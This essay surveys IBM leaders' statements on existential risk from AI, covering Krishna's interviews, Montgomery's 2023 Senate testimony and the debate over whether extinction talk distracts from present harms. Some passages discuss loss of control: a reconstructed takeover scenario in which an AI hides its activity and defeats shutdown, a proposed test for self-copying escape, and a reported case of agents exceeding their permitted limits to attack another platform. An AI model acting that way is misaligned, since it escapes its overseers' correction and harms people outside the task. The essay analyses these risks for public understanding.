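# IBM executives' views on existential risk from AI

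## The extinction warnings and the IBM leaders who answered them

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and IBM's leaders joined the debate over how seriously to take the warning. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive, has treated a machine takeover as far-fetched. Christina Montgomery, who chaired the company's AI ethics board, urged the US Senate to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and IBM has opposed government licences for powerful models. Some of the company's technical staff signed the warnings.

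### Loss of control and misuse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild does not count as an existential catastrophe, and neither do the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, however badly they hurt people.

AI leads to a catastrophe on that scale in two scenarios. In the first, loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. In the second, misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example through terrorism, cyberattacks or disinformation.

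The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, is concerned with what AI does rather than how it feels, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of people who signed one of the institute's letters. The argument is roughly that people could lose control of an AI system even if neither they nor the system meant any harm. Developers train a system to pursue an objective that does not quite match what they want. If the system is weak, it produces bad output and somebody fixes it, but a system that is good at making and carrying out complex plans may pursue the wrong objective effectively, by means its designers never foresaw. Beyond some level of ability, people may no longer be able to step in. Struckman and Kupiec quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March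 2023, had only a limited ability to plan in this way, and that it was hard to say the same of future releases.

Misuse starts with a person who already has a motive. The AI only has to be useful and obedient and does not need to outwit anyone, so much weaker systems can be dangerous. A company can defend against misuse by screening its customers, refusing certain requests and guarding its models from theft, but these measures help little if people cannot correct the system itself. Most misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, also falls far short of an existential risk, though a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen might come close.

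Misuse of AI and loss of control over it can overlap. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the fear that an AI might acquire the goal of destroying humanity through "human malice or engineering error". In the case of malice, misuse leads to loss of control. Still, people often worry about one without the other. GBH's *tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, signed the 2023 call for a pause although he worried more about criminals and terrorists with AI than about machines beyond human control. Likewise, IBM's Krishna takes AI-aided terrorism seriously, but that doesn't commit him to any view on loss of control. An executive who finds a machine takeover implausible may still think AI could lead to disaster in other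 ways.

### The warnings and the IBM names under them

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated March 22, 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked lawmakers for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

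The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its case for a pause rests on four questions, about propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilization. Critics of extinction talk also take the first two harms seriously, which helps explain why such a mixed group signed the letter. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, which does not support the figure of more than 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec gave in the spring of 2023.

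Signing the letter did not necessarily mean expecting a catastrophe. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, most of them early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, which never happened, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter evoke. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many wanted regulators or the public to pay attention, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down. Struckman and Kupiec concede that the sample is small and consists of people willing to answer, so the proportions may not hold for the whole list.

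The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 30, 2023, is a single sentence. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a US nonprofit, kept the statement short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let people who worried about them see how many others did. The sentence proposes no policy and does not explain how extinction would happen, so a person worried only about AI-designed pathogens could sign it as readily as one worried about loss of control. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was more specific in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He counted malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and asked governments and industry to also confront the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human existence.

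The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on October 22, 2025, when it released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no fixed end date. It had almost 65,000 signatures when the institute reported the release in its newsletter, and the institute has since counted more than 134,000.

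IBM employees signed both of the 2023 documents. Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, signed the pause letter. A week after the letter's date, *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) reproduced a partial list of signatories that includes his name. The Center for AI Safety lists Elliot Nelson, a research scientist at IBM Research, and Cheranellore (Vasu) Vasudevan, a senior technical staff member, as signatories of the extinction statement, and classes both as AI scientists. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that these two signed. Their job titles are there to identify them and do not mean that IBM endorsed the statement.

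No one who regularly speaks for IBM is among the names the center displays, though the page shows only part of the list until a reader requests the rest, so this is good evidence but not proof. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Microsoft, like IBM, earns much of its money from business customers, so the need to reassure such customers cannot by itself have kept executives off the list. But people decline to sign statements for many reasons, such as legal advice or dislike of the wording, so we can infer little from a missing name about what Krishna or Montgomery thought of extinction, and their own words are the only good evidence of that.

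### Who speaks for IBM

Krishna has the most authority of the four people whose statements matter here. He joined IBM's research centre in 1990, shortly before he completed a doctorate in electrical engineering, and later ran the research division. He became chief executive in April 2020 and chairman in January 2021. He has both a research background and a product to sell when he gives his opinions on what AI can do.

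Montgomery was IBM's vice president and chief privacy and trust officer, responsible for its privacy programme worldwide. She also chaired the AI Ethics Board, the internal body that decides the company's policies and practices on AI ethics. She had earlier been managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and secretary to the board of directors. She has since left IBM. The company's biographical page, *Christina Montgomery*, is written entirely in the past tense and gives no departure date. Her background is relevant to her testimony because she came to the subject as a lawyer concerned with compliance and had no record of forecasting machine intelligence.

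The other two are Darío Gil, the former director of IBM Research, and Chris Padilla, who led the company's government affairs work in 2023. Gil's position gave him credibility on technical questions. Padilla's job was to present IBM's case to lawmakers, and his statements in that role are best read as company policy.

IBM sells AI software and services to other businesses, which typically use them for defined tasks. It does not build the largest models. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected a few other firms first, so IBM's leaders had less to lose from the pause than from public fear of AI in general.

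### Before 2020

IBM researchers had answered this kind of warning well before ChatGPT. In May 2016, Eadicicco (2016), in *IBM Researcher*, asked Murray Campbell whether people had real reason to fear AI, as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had suggested. "I definitely think it's overblown," Campbell replied. He was a research scientist and senior manager who had joined IBM in 1989 to help build Deep Blue, the computer that later beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

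Campbell gave two reasons. First, he said that research on AI safety and ethics was worthwhile, but that it would be decades before such questions really mattered. Second, he said the "big danger right now" was failing to follow up on AI, because society would then miss out on large benefits in health care, self-driving cars and education. He attributed this second view to one of IBM's senior vice presidents as well, whom he did not name.

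Campbell raised a third consideration when he discussed jobs with Eadicicco. He said AI systems would have gaps in their knowledge for many years, and that the practical remedy was to pair them with people, who have general intelligence and common sense. Although he was talking about employment, this also bears on safety, because people keep some control over a machine that cannot manage without a human partner. The argument gives no reassurance about machines that no longer need one.

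Campbell's main argument was a forecast, not a claim that loss of control is impossible, so its force depends on the forecast being right. The interview includes a reason to doubt it. Two months earlier, Google's AlphaGo program had beaten one of the world's best Go players, and Eadicicco noted that many experts had thought this was at least a decade away. Campbell agreed that it was a big milestone but pointed out that a board game is much tidier than the real world, where information is missing or unreliable and language gets in the way. That was a fair description of what AI could not yet do in 2016, but a weak basis for a prediction measured in decades. Within seven years, the pause letter described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

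The argument from forgone benefits has a different weakness. Hardly anyone disputes that caution means giving up some benefits, and the argument works well against people who would give up medical AI out of vague unease. It is less effective against an existential risk, because a society can adopt a delayed technology later but cannot recover from extinction. To make his case, Campbell would have needed to argue that the probability of extinction was negligible or that safety research could safely wait. He half agreed with the other side about the research, which he called worthwhile already.

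In January 2015 Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who later worked on AI ethics at IBM, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for research into how to make AI robust and beneficial. She was a professor at the time, so she was not signing for IBM. The research agenda attached to the letter covered near-term matters such as self-driving cars, privacy and jobs. It also covered the "control problem", which is whether people can still fix a system after finding that they built it wrongly, and the possibility that superintelligent systems might no longer act in accordance with human wishes.

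Rossi said it was important for everybody to know that AI researchers were seriously thinking about such concerns. Her tone differs from Campbell's, but they disagreed less than it appears. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, had circulated the 2015 letter to find common ground between researchers who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk and others who thought the press had exaggerated the danger. Campbell also thought safety research worthwhile and could have accepted much of the letter. They disagreed about urgency. Rossi wanted the research under way and the public aware of it, while Campbell expected that the questions could wait for decades.

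## Krishna on machine takeover, misuse and AGI

Since 2023 Arvind Krishna has said that a machine takeover is very unlikely, at least for decades, and that there is better reason to worry about what people will do with AI. He usually says this in a sentence or two, in interviews mainly about jobs, IBM's products or the cost of AI. No single interview contains a complete argument, so this section draws his reasons from several.

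### Statements in 2023

At Think 2023, IBM's annual conference, Krishna said AI was not yet ready to run without human oversight because it still presented made-up information as fact. "If the consequence is massive, I would be a little cautious," he said (quoted in Millward, 2023, *IBM Think 2023*). The remark was about unreliable software and implies that people should stay in charge of it.

He answered the extinction warnings more directly in a mid-2023 interview with Barron's, which the investor website Channelchek summarised in *Did IBM Just Flip-Flop on AI and Job Losses?* He called the idea that AI might become smarter than people and wipe them out "a pretty big stretch". (The word "bunk" in the summary is Channelchek's paraphrase.) Krishna said current systems were great at memorization and pattern matching but did not yet have a knowledge representation, meaning an explicit store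 of facts and relations that a program can reason from, and could not manipulate symbols according to rules. "They do math by memory, not by understanding math," he said. He was describing the technology of 2023, and his claims may not hold for later systems.

Krishna's best-known remarks come from an interview with the Sunday Times of London, published on October 22, 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI* (Armitage, 2023) reports that he dismissed as "far-fetched" the idea that AI systems could conspire to attack humans. Only "far-fetched" is in quotation marks, so we can't tell whether Krishna or the reporter chose the word "conspire". The word matters because humans could lose control of AI without the hostile intent that a conspiracy requires.

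Krishna was much more worried about misuse. He asked whether people would use AI for terrorism, bioterrorism, cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure, and said, "That is a good topic to worry about." He also feared that propagandists would write a different false message for each voter, which he called "an amplification of intensity we have not had before". Business Insider's *This is how to futureproof your career in an AI world* (2023) reported from the same interview that he considered misinformation and threats to national security the two greatest dangers. "I don't get paranoid," he said, but he thought many of those fears were well founded.

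Armitage presented these views alongside an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that an AI system would go "catastrophically wrong". The two men may have disagreed less than this comparison suggests, because Amodei's phrase could cover many kinds of disaster and Krishna was dismissing only one of them.

Four days later Krishna accepted an award from the Committee for Economic Development, a US business group, and told the audience that some of the more "fantastical pronouncements" about AI were just that. AI was "not going to take over from humanity", he said, "at least for the next few decades" (Gordon and Murray, 2023, *Tech CEOs differ on AI*). His forecast therefore has a time limit, as Murray Campbell's did in 2016, and leaves open the possibility of a takeover within the lifetime of people now at school.

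### The 2025 interviews

Krishna returned to the subject in May 2025, during an hour of analysts' questions at Think. AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI* quotes him as saying that it was "ludicrous" to think of AI becoming autonomous and taking over like Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He then predicted that "digital workers", meaning AI agents, would outnumber human workers ten to one. He expected people to manage those agents and become more productive. He did not say how one person would check the work of ten agents, although his confidence that AI won't take over depends partly on somebody doing so.

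Krishna made his most precise statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an interview for The Verge's Decoder podcast, released in early December 2025. In the transcript, *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans in the AI era*, he put the odds that "the current set of known technologies gets us to AGI" at 0 to 1 per cent. He said large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were here to stay and would unlock trillions of dollars of productivity. But he described them as statistical, and asked where the "deterministic piece" and the "knowledge piece" were.

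His proposed remedy was to fuse language models with the "hard knowledge" that people have spent thousands of years discovering. He mentioned neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, but his idea was broader. Even with that addition, he was only "a maybe" on AGI. He expected the next technology to come from universities and said nobody could predict it now, just as nobody in 2016 could have predicted today's language models.

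Krishna did not define AGI, and his interviewer, Nilay Patel, had just complained that no one could. Benchmarks and workplace results are relevant to Krishna's estimate of 0 to 1 per cent if AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but they may be barely relevant if it means a machine that understands the world as people do. Without a definition, Krishna could accept almost any new achievement without changing his estimate.

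### The data-centre sum

In the same interview Krishna used some arithmetic to argue that the companies chasing AGI would not earn back their money. He estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with equipment cost about $80 billion, and that companies had announced roughly 100 gigawatts in all:

100 gigawatts × $80 billion per gigawatt = $8 trillion

$8 trillion × 10% a year = $800 billion a year

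Krishna said the companies would need about $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest". His figures imply a 10 per cent rate, though he did not state it. For scale, Fortune (2025) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world's data centres were using around 55 gigawatts in total.

Krishna also said that owners would have to discard and replace the equipment after five years. Spreading $8 trillion over five years adds $1.6 trillion a year, twice the annual interest, so on his own assumptions his calculation understates the problem. Other assumptions favour his argument, since he used the prices of the day and assumed that companies would build everything they had announced. Williams, in *Trillions in AI spend, "Near Zero" Odds of AGI from Today's Tech*, reports that he also expected better hardware, models and software to cut costs roughly 30-fold over about five years.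 That could make some of the investments profitable, or it could make the older data centres obsolete sooner.

By June 2026 he had raised the figures to 125 gigawatts and $8 trillion to $12 trillion, which he gave in *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, a Masters of Scale podcast recorded before a live audience. That would require close to $1 trillion in profit and, at best, $4 trillion in extra revenue. He asked, "Where exactly is that going to come from?"

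Even if every figure is right, the calculation addresses whether the investment would pay off, not whether AGI is possible. A company could build AGI and still lose money because rivals offered something similar and drove prices down, much as Krishna expects to happen with today's large models. Or it could earn a good return on ordinary business software and never come near AGI. The calculation also assumes that Krishna's doubts about AGI are right, so it cannot support them. He told Patel that the companies believed one of them would win the entire market, and a firm that owned the only machine able to do most human work might well make $800 billion a year. If investors lose faith and cut off the money, that may delay AGI but would not rule it out.

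### No change of view in 2026

In his 2026 interviews, Krishna showed no change of mind about an AI takeover or AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026) reports that when he again met analysts at Think in May, he rejected the idea of AI becoming autonomous "in the consciousness sense" and described it as a powerful tool under human control. The wording is the reporter's. The argument that humans could lose control of AI does not depend on AI being conscious.

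Krishna still doubted AI's reliability. According to *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'* (Millward, 2026), he thought AI would remain too risky for financial transactions and other work that needs 99.9999 per cent accuracy. In interviews in India that November, Krishna discussed regulation and open-weight models.

Krishna did go on to describe more impressive AI capabilities. In his article *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna*, Krishna (2026) described a test in which IBM ran 3,000 AI agents at once. One task was to design hardware to correct errors in quantum computers. For $299, a leading proprietary model produced a design that he called a 204-fold speedup. He drew a lesson about costs from this and did not connect it with AGI.

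### The case for his view

Krishna's case is stronger than the word "ludicrous" suggests, though it has to be pieced together. He has said that language models work by statistics and lack a reliable store of knowledge, and that enlarging them will not produce AGI. In *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, Perrigo (2025) raised the "bitter lesson", the finding that general systems tend to beat specialised ones, and Krishna politely disagreed. He said answers that are right 90 per cent of the time may do for some purposes, but a system controlling a blast furnace has to be right every time.

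Krishna has not stated the remaining steps of the argument, so they are reconstructed here. A takeover would be a long project in which the AI had to acquire resources, hide what it was doing and defeat repeated attempts to shut it down. One bad mistake could expose it, and small error rates add up quickly over many steps. In June 2026 Krishna guessed that AI doing a constrained job such as customer service was about 95 per cent correct. If each step of a 50-step plan had a 95 per cent chance of success, with no second attempts, the plan would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Greater reliability would need a technology that nobody has invented, and its arrival would give people some warning.

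This argument is reasonable for an unreliable system working alone, but it is much weaker if the system can notice its mistakes. Krishna himself told Masters of Scale that IBM has one model check another's work. If a checker caught nine errors in ten, each step would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and the same plan would work about 78 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many steps a takeover would need or how many could fail without ending it. But Krishna's argument requires a statistical system to stay unreliable, and the example shows how checking could make one more reliable.

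### From "no AGI" to "no takeover"

Listeners can easily combine Krishna's two claims into the argument that a takeover is impossible because current methods will not produce AGI. He never made that argument outright, and it has two gaps.

Krishna's odds cover only "known technologies". He suspects that another technology is coming but says he can't predict it, which is hard to reconcile with confidence about the next few decades. GPT-4 came only six years after the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

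The other gap is that a takeover may not require AGI. Krishna thinks reading a client's motives will remain a human task for at least ten years, but an AI that can't do this might still be very good at breaking into computers, copying itself and persuading people. Such an AI could be dangerous if businesses had already handed much of their work to AI agents, as Krishna expects them to.

AI's mathematical results in late 2026 count heavily against one of his reasons, that AI does "math by memory". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a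 wave of AI results. A model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written, so that description is no longer fair, though it may have been in 2023.

Krishna could reply that these successes support his recipe, because researchers pair language models with proof checkers, programs that verify each step by strict logical rules. That reply has some merit, but OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18 and it was translated into the checker's language the next day, which suggests that the checker only confirmed the argument. If the reply is right, developers may already have begun the fusion he thought was missing, which makes his low odds less reassuring. However, mathematics offers clear goals and easy tests of success, and a system that is brilliant at proofs may be poor at running a long operation in the real world, where it would meet resistance. The proofs also don't show whether a system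 would act against people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further than the proofs do. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every contributor expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down by a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is hard to reconcile with Krishna's forecast of several safe decades. It might still be compatible with his 0 to 1 per cent, if automated researchers discovered the new technology that he expects from universities. The group's forecast rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. AI that beat experts at most tasks would remove Krishna's main ground for calling a takeover far-fetched, but the likelihood of a takeover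 also depends on what the systems aim at and how well people can restrain them.

The evidence on whether AI can be restrained is less reassuring than Krishna's description of a tool under human control. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had exceeded their permitted limits and attacked another company's platform. The incident shows that agents can act against their developers' wishes without AGI or consciousness. It fell far short of a takeover, and it does not show that people could not stop a more capable system. To cause extinction, an AI would have to defeat every attempt to correct it and then do something that nobody survived. Neither the proofs nor METR's findings establish that an AI could do this.

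### When misuse is existential

Krishna often contrasts misuse with takeover, but he has not said that only rogue machines could end humanity. One of the misuses he worries about, a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI, could in principle be an existential catastrophe, even though the AI would have done only what its users asked.

The likelihood of misuse depends partly on whether AI gives dangerous skills to people who lack them. Krishna thinks it has done so in computer security. He told Masters of Scale that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found nothing in IBM's tests that experts could not find with other models. But it was much easier to use, he said, so someone with average skills could now do what had once taken an expert. He suggested that the number of states capable of serious cyberattacks might grow from three or four to a couple of dozen.

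Krishna did not extend the point to biology, where it applies only in part. An attacker can test malicious software on a laptop, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Most terrorists also want something from the survivors, and even a terrible pandemic would probably miss some isolated communities, so most bioterrorism would fall well short of extinction. Still, Krishna's reasons for doubting a takeover do not rule out this kind of misuse, because a model with no deterministic piece and no goals of its own could help a biologist who knows how to check its answers.

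His preferred safeguards do not fit this case well. In October 2025, Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* quoted him as saying that existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer protection, could catch people who purposefully misused AI. He was answering a general question about regulation, and he may well be right about fraud. But such laws work mostly by punishing offenders afterwards, which does little to deter an attacker who is willing to die and would be impossible after an extinction.

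## Montgomery's testimony and the case for putting present harms first

Krishna would rely largely on existing laws to deal with people who misuse AI. On May 16, 2023, Christina Montgomery gave a fuller account of the rules IBM wanted when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus. She asked for strict rules on risky uses of AI, opposed a pause and did not mention extinction. She testified eight weeks after the pause letter came out and two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement.

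### Precision regulation

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) argued that Congress should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, a policy IBM calls precision regulation. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help to put together a desk or an airplane, although the rules for desks and airplanes are not mainly rules about wrenches. She left this comparison out of her spoken statement, where she said that AI was "just a tool".

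The policy had four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, so a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. The government would define which uses were high-risk. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and developers would disclose technical information about their models and training data. Companies that used AI for high-risk purposes would have to assess its effects on the public and test it for bias.

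IBM did not devise this policy as a reply to the extinction warnings. In Smart Talks with IBM's *Responsible AI* (2023), a podcast episode that IBM paid for, Montgomery said the company had published it in 2020. She also gave the main argument for it, that technology changes too fast for rules about the technology to keep up. A rule about a particular kind of model may soon be out of date, but a rule about lending decisions still makes sense when a bank switches to another kind of model.

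The policy does not exclude extinction in principle. Montgomery wrote that regulators could judge a risk partly by the size and likelihood of the harm. If a regulator multiplied the two, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people would count as eight million expected deaths, which would put it near the top of any list of risks. A regulator who thought the probability was practically zero could still leave it out. Montgomery gave no probability, and her examples of uses that raise particular concern were police investigations and credit applications.

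She answered further questions in writing on June 5, six days after the extinction statement came out. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for a way to find gaps in existing regulators' powers, a federal law that would override state laws on the same concerns, and enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action", which would let injured people sue. At the hearing, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had said that her proposed duty of care fitted the idea of a private right of action, and she had replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Her later answer gave up one way of making companies pay for the present harms she cared about. The senators had asked about topics including children's mental health, liability and the use of artists' work as training data, and she did not mention extinction in her answers.

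### A new agency, licences and a pause

Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and both he and Marcus supported a new agency. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances". When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she replied, "I don't think so." He then asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, and she said, "some of them, potentially, yes." The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, shows Graham interrupting her repeatedly, and she never explained which tools she meant. Her answer was hesitant, but it was still a concession, because IBM later campaigned against licences for powerful models.

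Montgomery dropped her opposition to an agency later that morning. Senator Cory Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked whether she could imagine AI needing something similarly specific. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether Congress should work out the right agency, she replied that it needed the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI "and to understand emerging risks as well. So, yes." She apparently wanted existing regulators to act first and did not rule out a new one. But she also agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators were short of money and legal powers, which weakens the case for relying on them.

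Montgomery wrote that the country did not need a pause because "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". She was right in the sense that OpenAI could have switched off GPT-4 in May 2023. Marcus told the same hearing that current systems were "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", meaning mainly that their makers could not reliably prevent them from producing falsehoods and bad advice. Neither point settles the dispute, because the letter's signatories wanted to delay systems more powerful than GPT-4. Montgomery gave no evidence that people would be able to control those systems.

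Montgomery made a better argument when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether a pause would help people write safety standards. "I'm not sure how practical it is to pause," she said, adding that safety protocols should be a priority anyway. Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and Marcus agreed, although he had signed the letter. The impracticality of a pause is a good objection to the proposed remedy, but it does not bear on the size of the danger.

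### Senator Kennedy's hypothesis

Montgomery came closest to discussing extinction when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms in plain English. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might damage the technology by regulating it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it, intentionally or not, to "kill all of us".

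Montgomery, who answered first, said companies should disclose their training data and how their models perform. When Kennedy pressed her for actual rules, she said Congress should define the highest-risk uses, pointed out that the European Union's planned AI Act would outlaw some uses, and asked for impact assessments.

Marcus proposed a safety review before any AI system was widely released to the public, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also wanted an agency with the power to recall products, and public money for safety research. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence, along with independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. One such test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

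These answers fit Kennedy's third assumption better than Montgomery's did. Someone willing to kill everyone would not file an honest impact assessment, and enforcement of a ban on that use would come too late if the first offence succeeded. Altman's tests would at least check for the dangerous ability before release, though they would help only if they could detect it. In Montgomery's defence, Kennedy kept interrupting, and she may have been answering his second assumption, a warning against clumsy regulation.

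### Did she call extinction a distraction?

Montgomery did not say at the hearing that extinction was a distraction. She came closest during the exchange with Coons, when she returned to the idea of a new agency and said, "we don't want to slow down regulation to address real risks right now." When Senator Peter Welch later asked about the perils of creating an agency, she named the risk of not holding companies accountable "for the harms that they're causing today". Both times she worried that building a new institution would cause delay, and she did not blame the people who warn of extinction.

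Montgomery's omission of existential risk tells us a little more. She opened by listing bias, misinformation, misuse and harmful content, and told the senators, "these are the right questions." Soon afterwards Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked all three witnesses to respond. Montgomery talked about jobs and training. Marcus, not Montgomery, said that unemployment was not really Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was.

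On the record, Montgomery put present harms first and passed up at least two chances to discuss extinction. Her views on whether extinction is likely, or whether talking about it does damage, can only be inferred. She may have thought extinction far-fetched, as Krishna does, or she may have kept to the subjects she knew as a privacy lawyer.

Other people at IBM have been more direct. David Cox, the vice president for AI models at IBM Research, told Ian Krietzberg on the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations* that there was "something distracting about the AGI narrative". (The chapter title "AGI is a distraction" is the show's wording, not his.) Cox's first complaint was about engineering. He said language models were fluent but unreliable, and that people who believed they were talking to a superintelligence would trust it when they shouldn't. He preferred to treat AI as software, with a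 specification and known limits.

Krietzberg then listed harms such as bias, pollution and disinformation, and suggested that superintelligence was a convenient distraction from them. Cox agreed. He declined to comment on anyone's motives but called it "suspicious at some level" to direct attention away from such harms and towards "science fiction". He added that fears of an escaped Terminator distract from regulating AI's uses, which he considered a better idea. Montgomery had supported the same policy but had not connected it to the distraction argument.

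Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, spoke for the company in another interview with Krietzberg, in early 2025. "Definitely we are not in the camp of existential risk," he said. His reason was that an existential risk would require consciousness, which he did not expect from systems that predict the next word. Krietzberg had just described a machine that kills people because they might stop it making paperclips, and such a machine would not have to be conscious.

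### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Cox stated the distraction argument in passing. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. Society has limited attention, legislative time and research money to spend on the risks of AI.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise go to the harms AI already causes.
3. Those harms deserve it more.

This argument implies that people should talk less about extinction, even if they believe it is possible. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for instance, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention when highly capable models already need governing. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a recent report by Britain's House of Lords judged apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they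 must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

The first premise is clearly true of a single Senate hearing but less clearly true over several years, because alarm can attract attention and money that would not otherwise have gone to AI. Marcus told the senators that he had signed the pause letter partly to call attention to how serious the problems were, and he spent most of his testimony discussing falsehoods, manipulation and bad medical advice from AI.

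The third premise combines a forecast with a judgement about values. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* supports this position by arguing that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, until planning around them becomes impractical. That is a good reason to avoid detailed plans for 2060, but an uncertain risk may still be large, and the argument applies less to near-term forecasts like the AI Futures Project's.

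Present harms and extinction may also be less separate than the premise implies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a public that no longer believes official information would cope badly with an engineered pandemic. In that case, work on disinformation would help with both present harms and existential risk.

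### Evidence of displacement

The second premise is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

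Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. If reading about extinction made people less worried about present harms, an experiment of this size should have had a good chance of detecting the effect.

However, a person answering a survey can be very worried about two things at once, while a committee has to divide limited time among subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if the public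 stayed just as worried.

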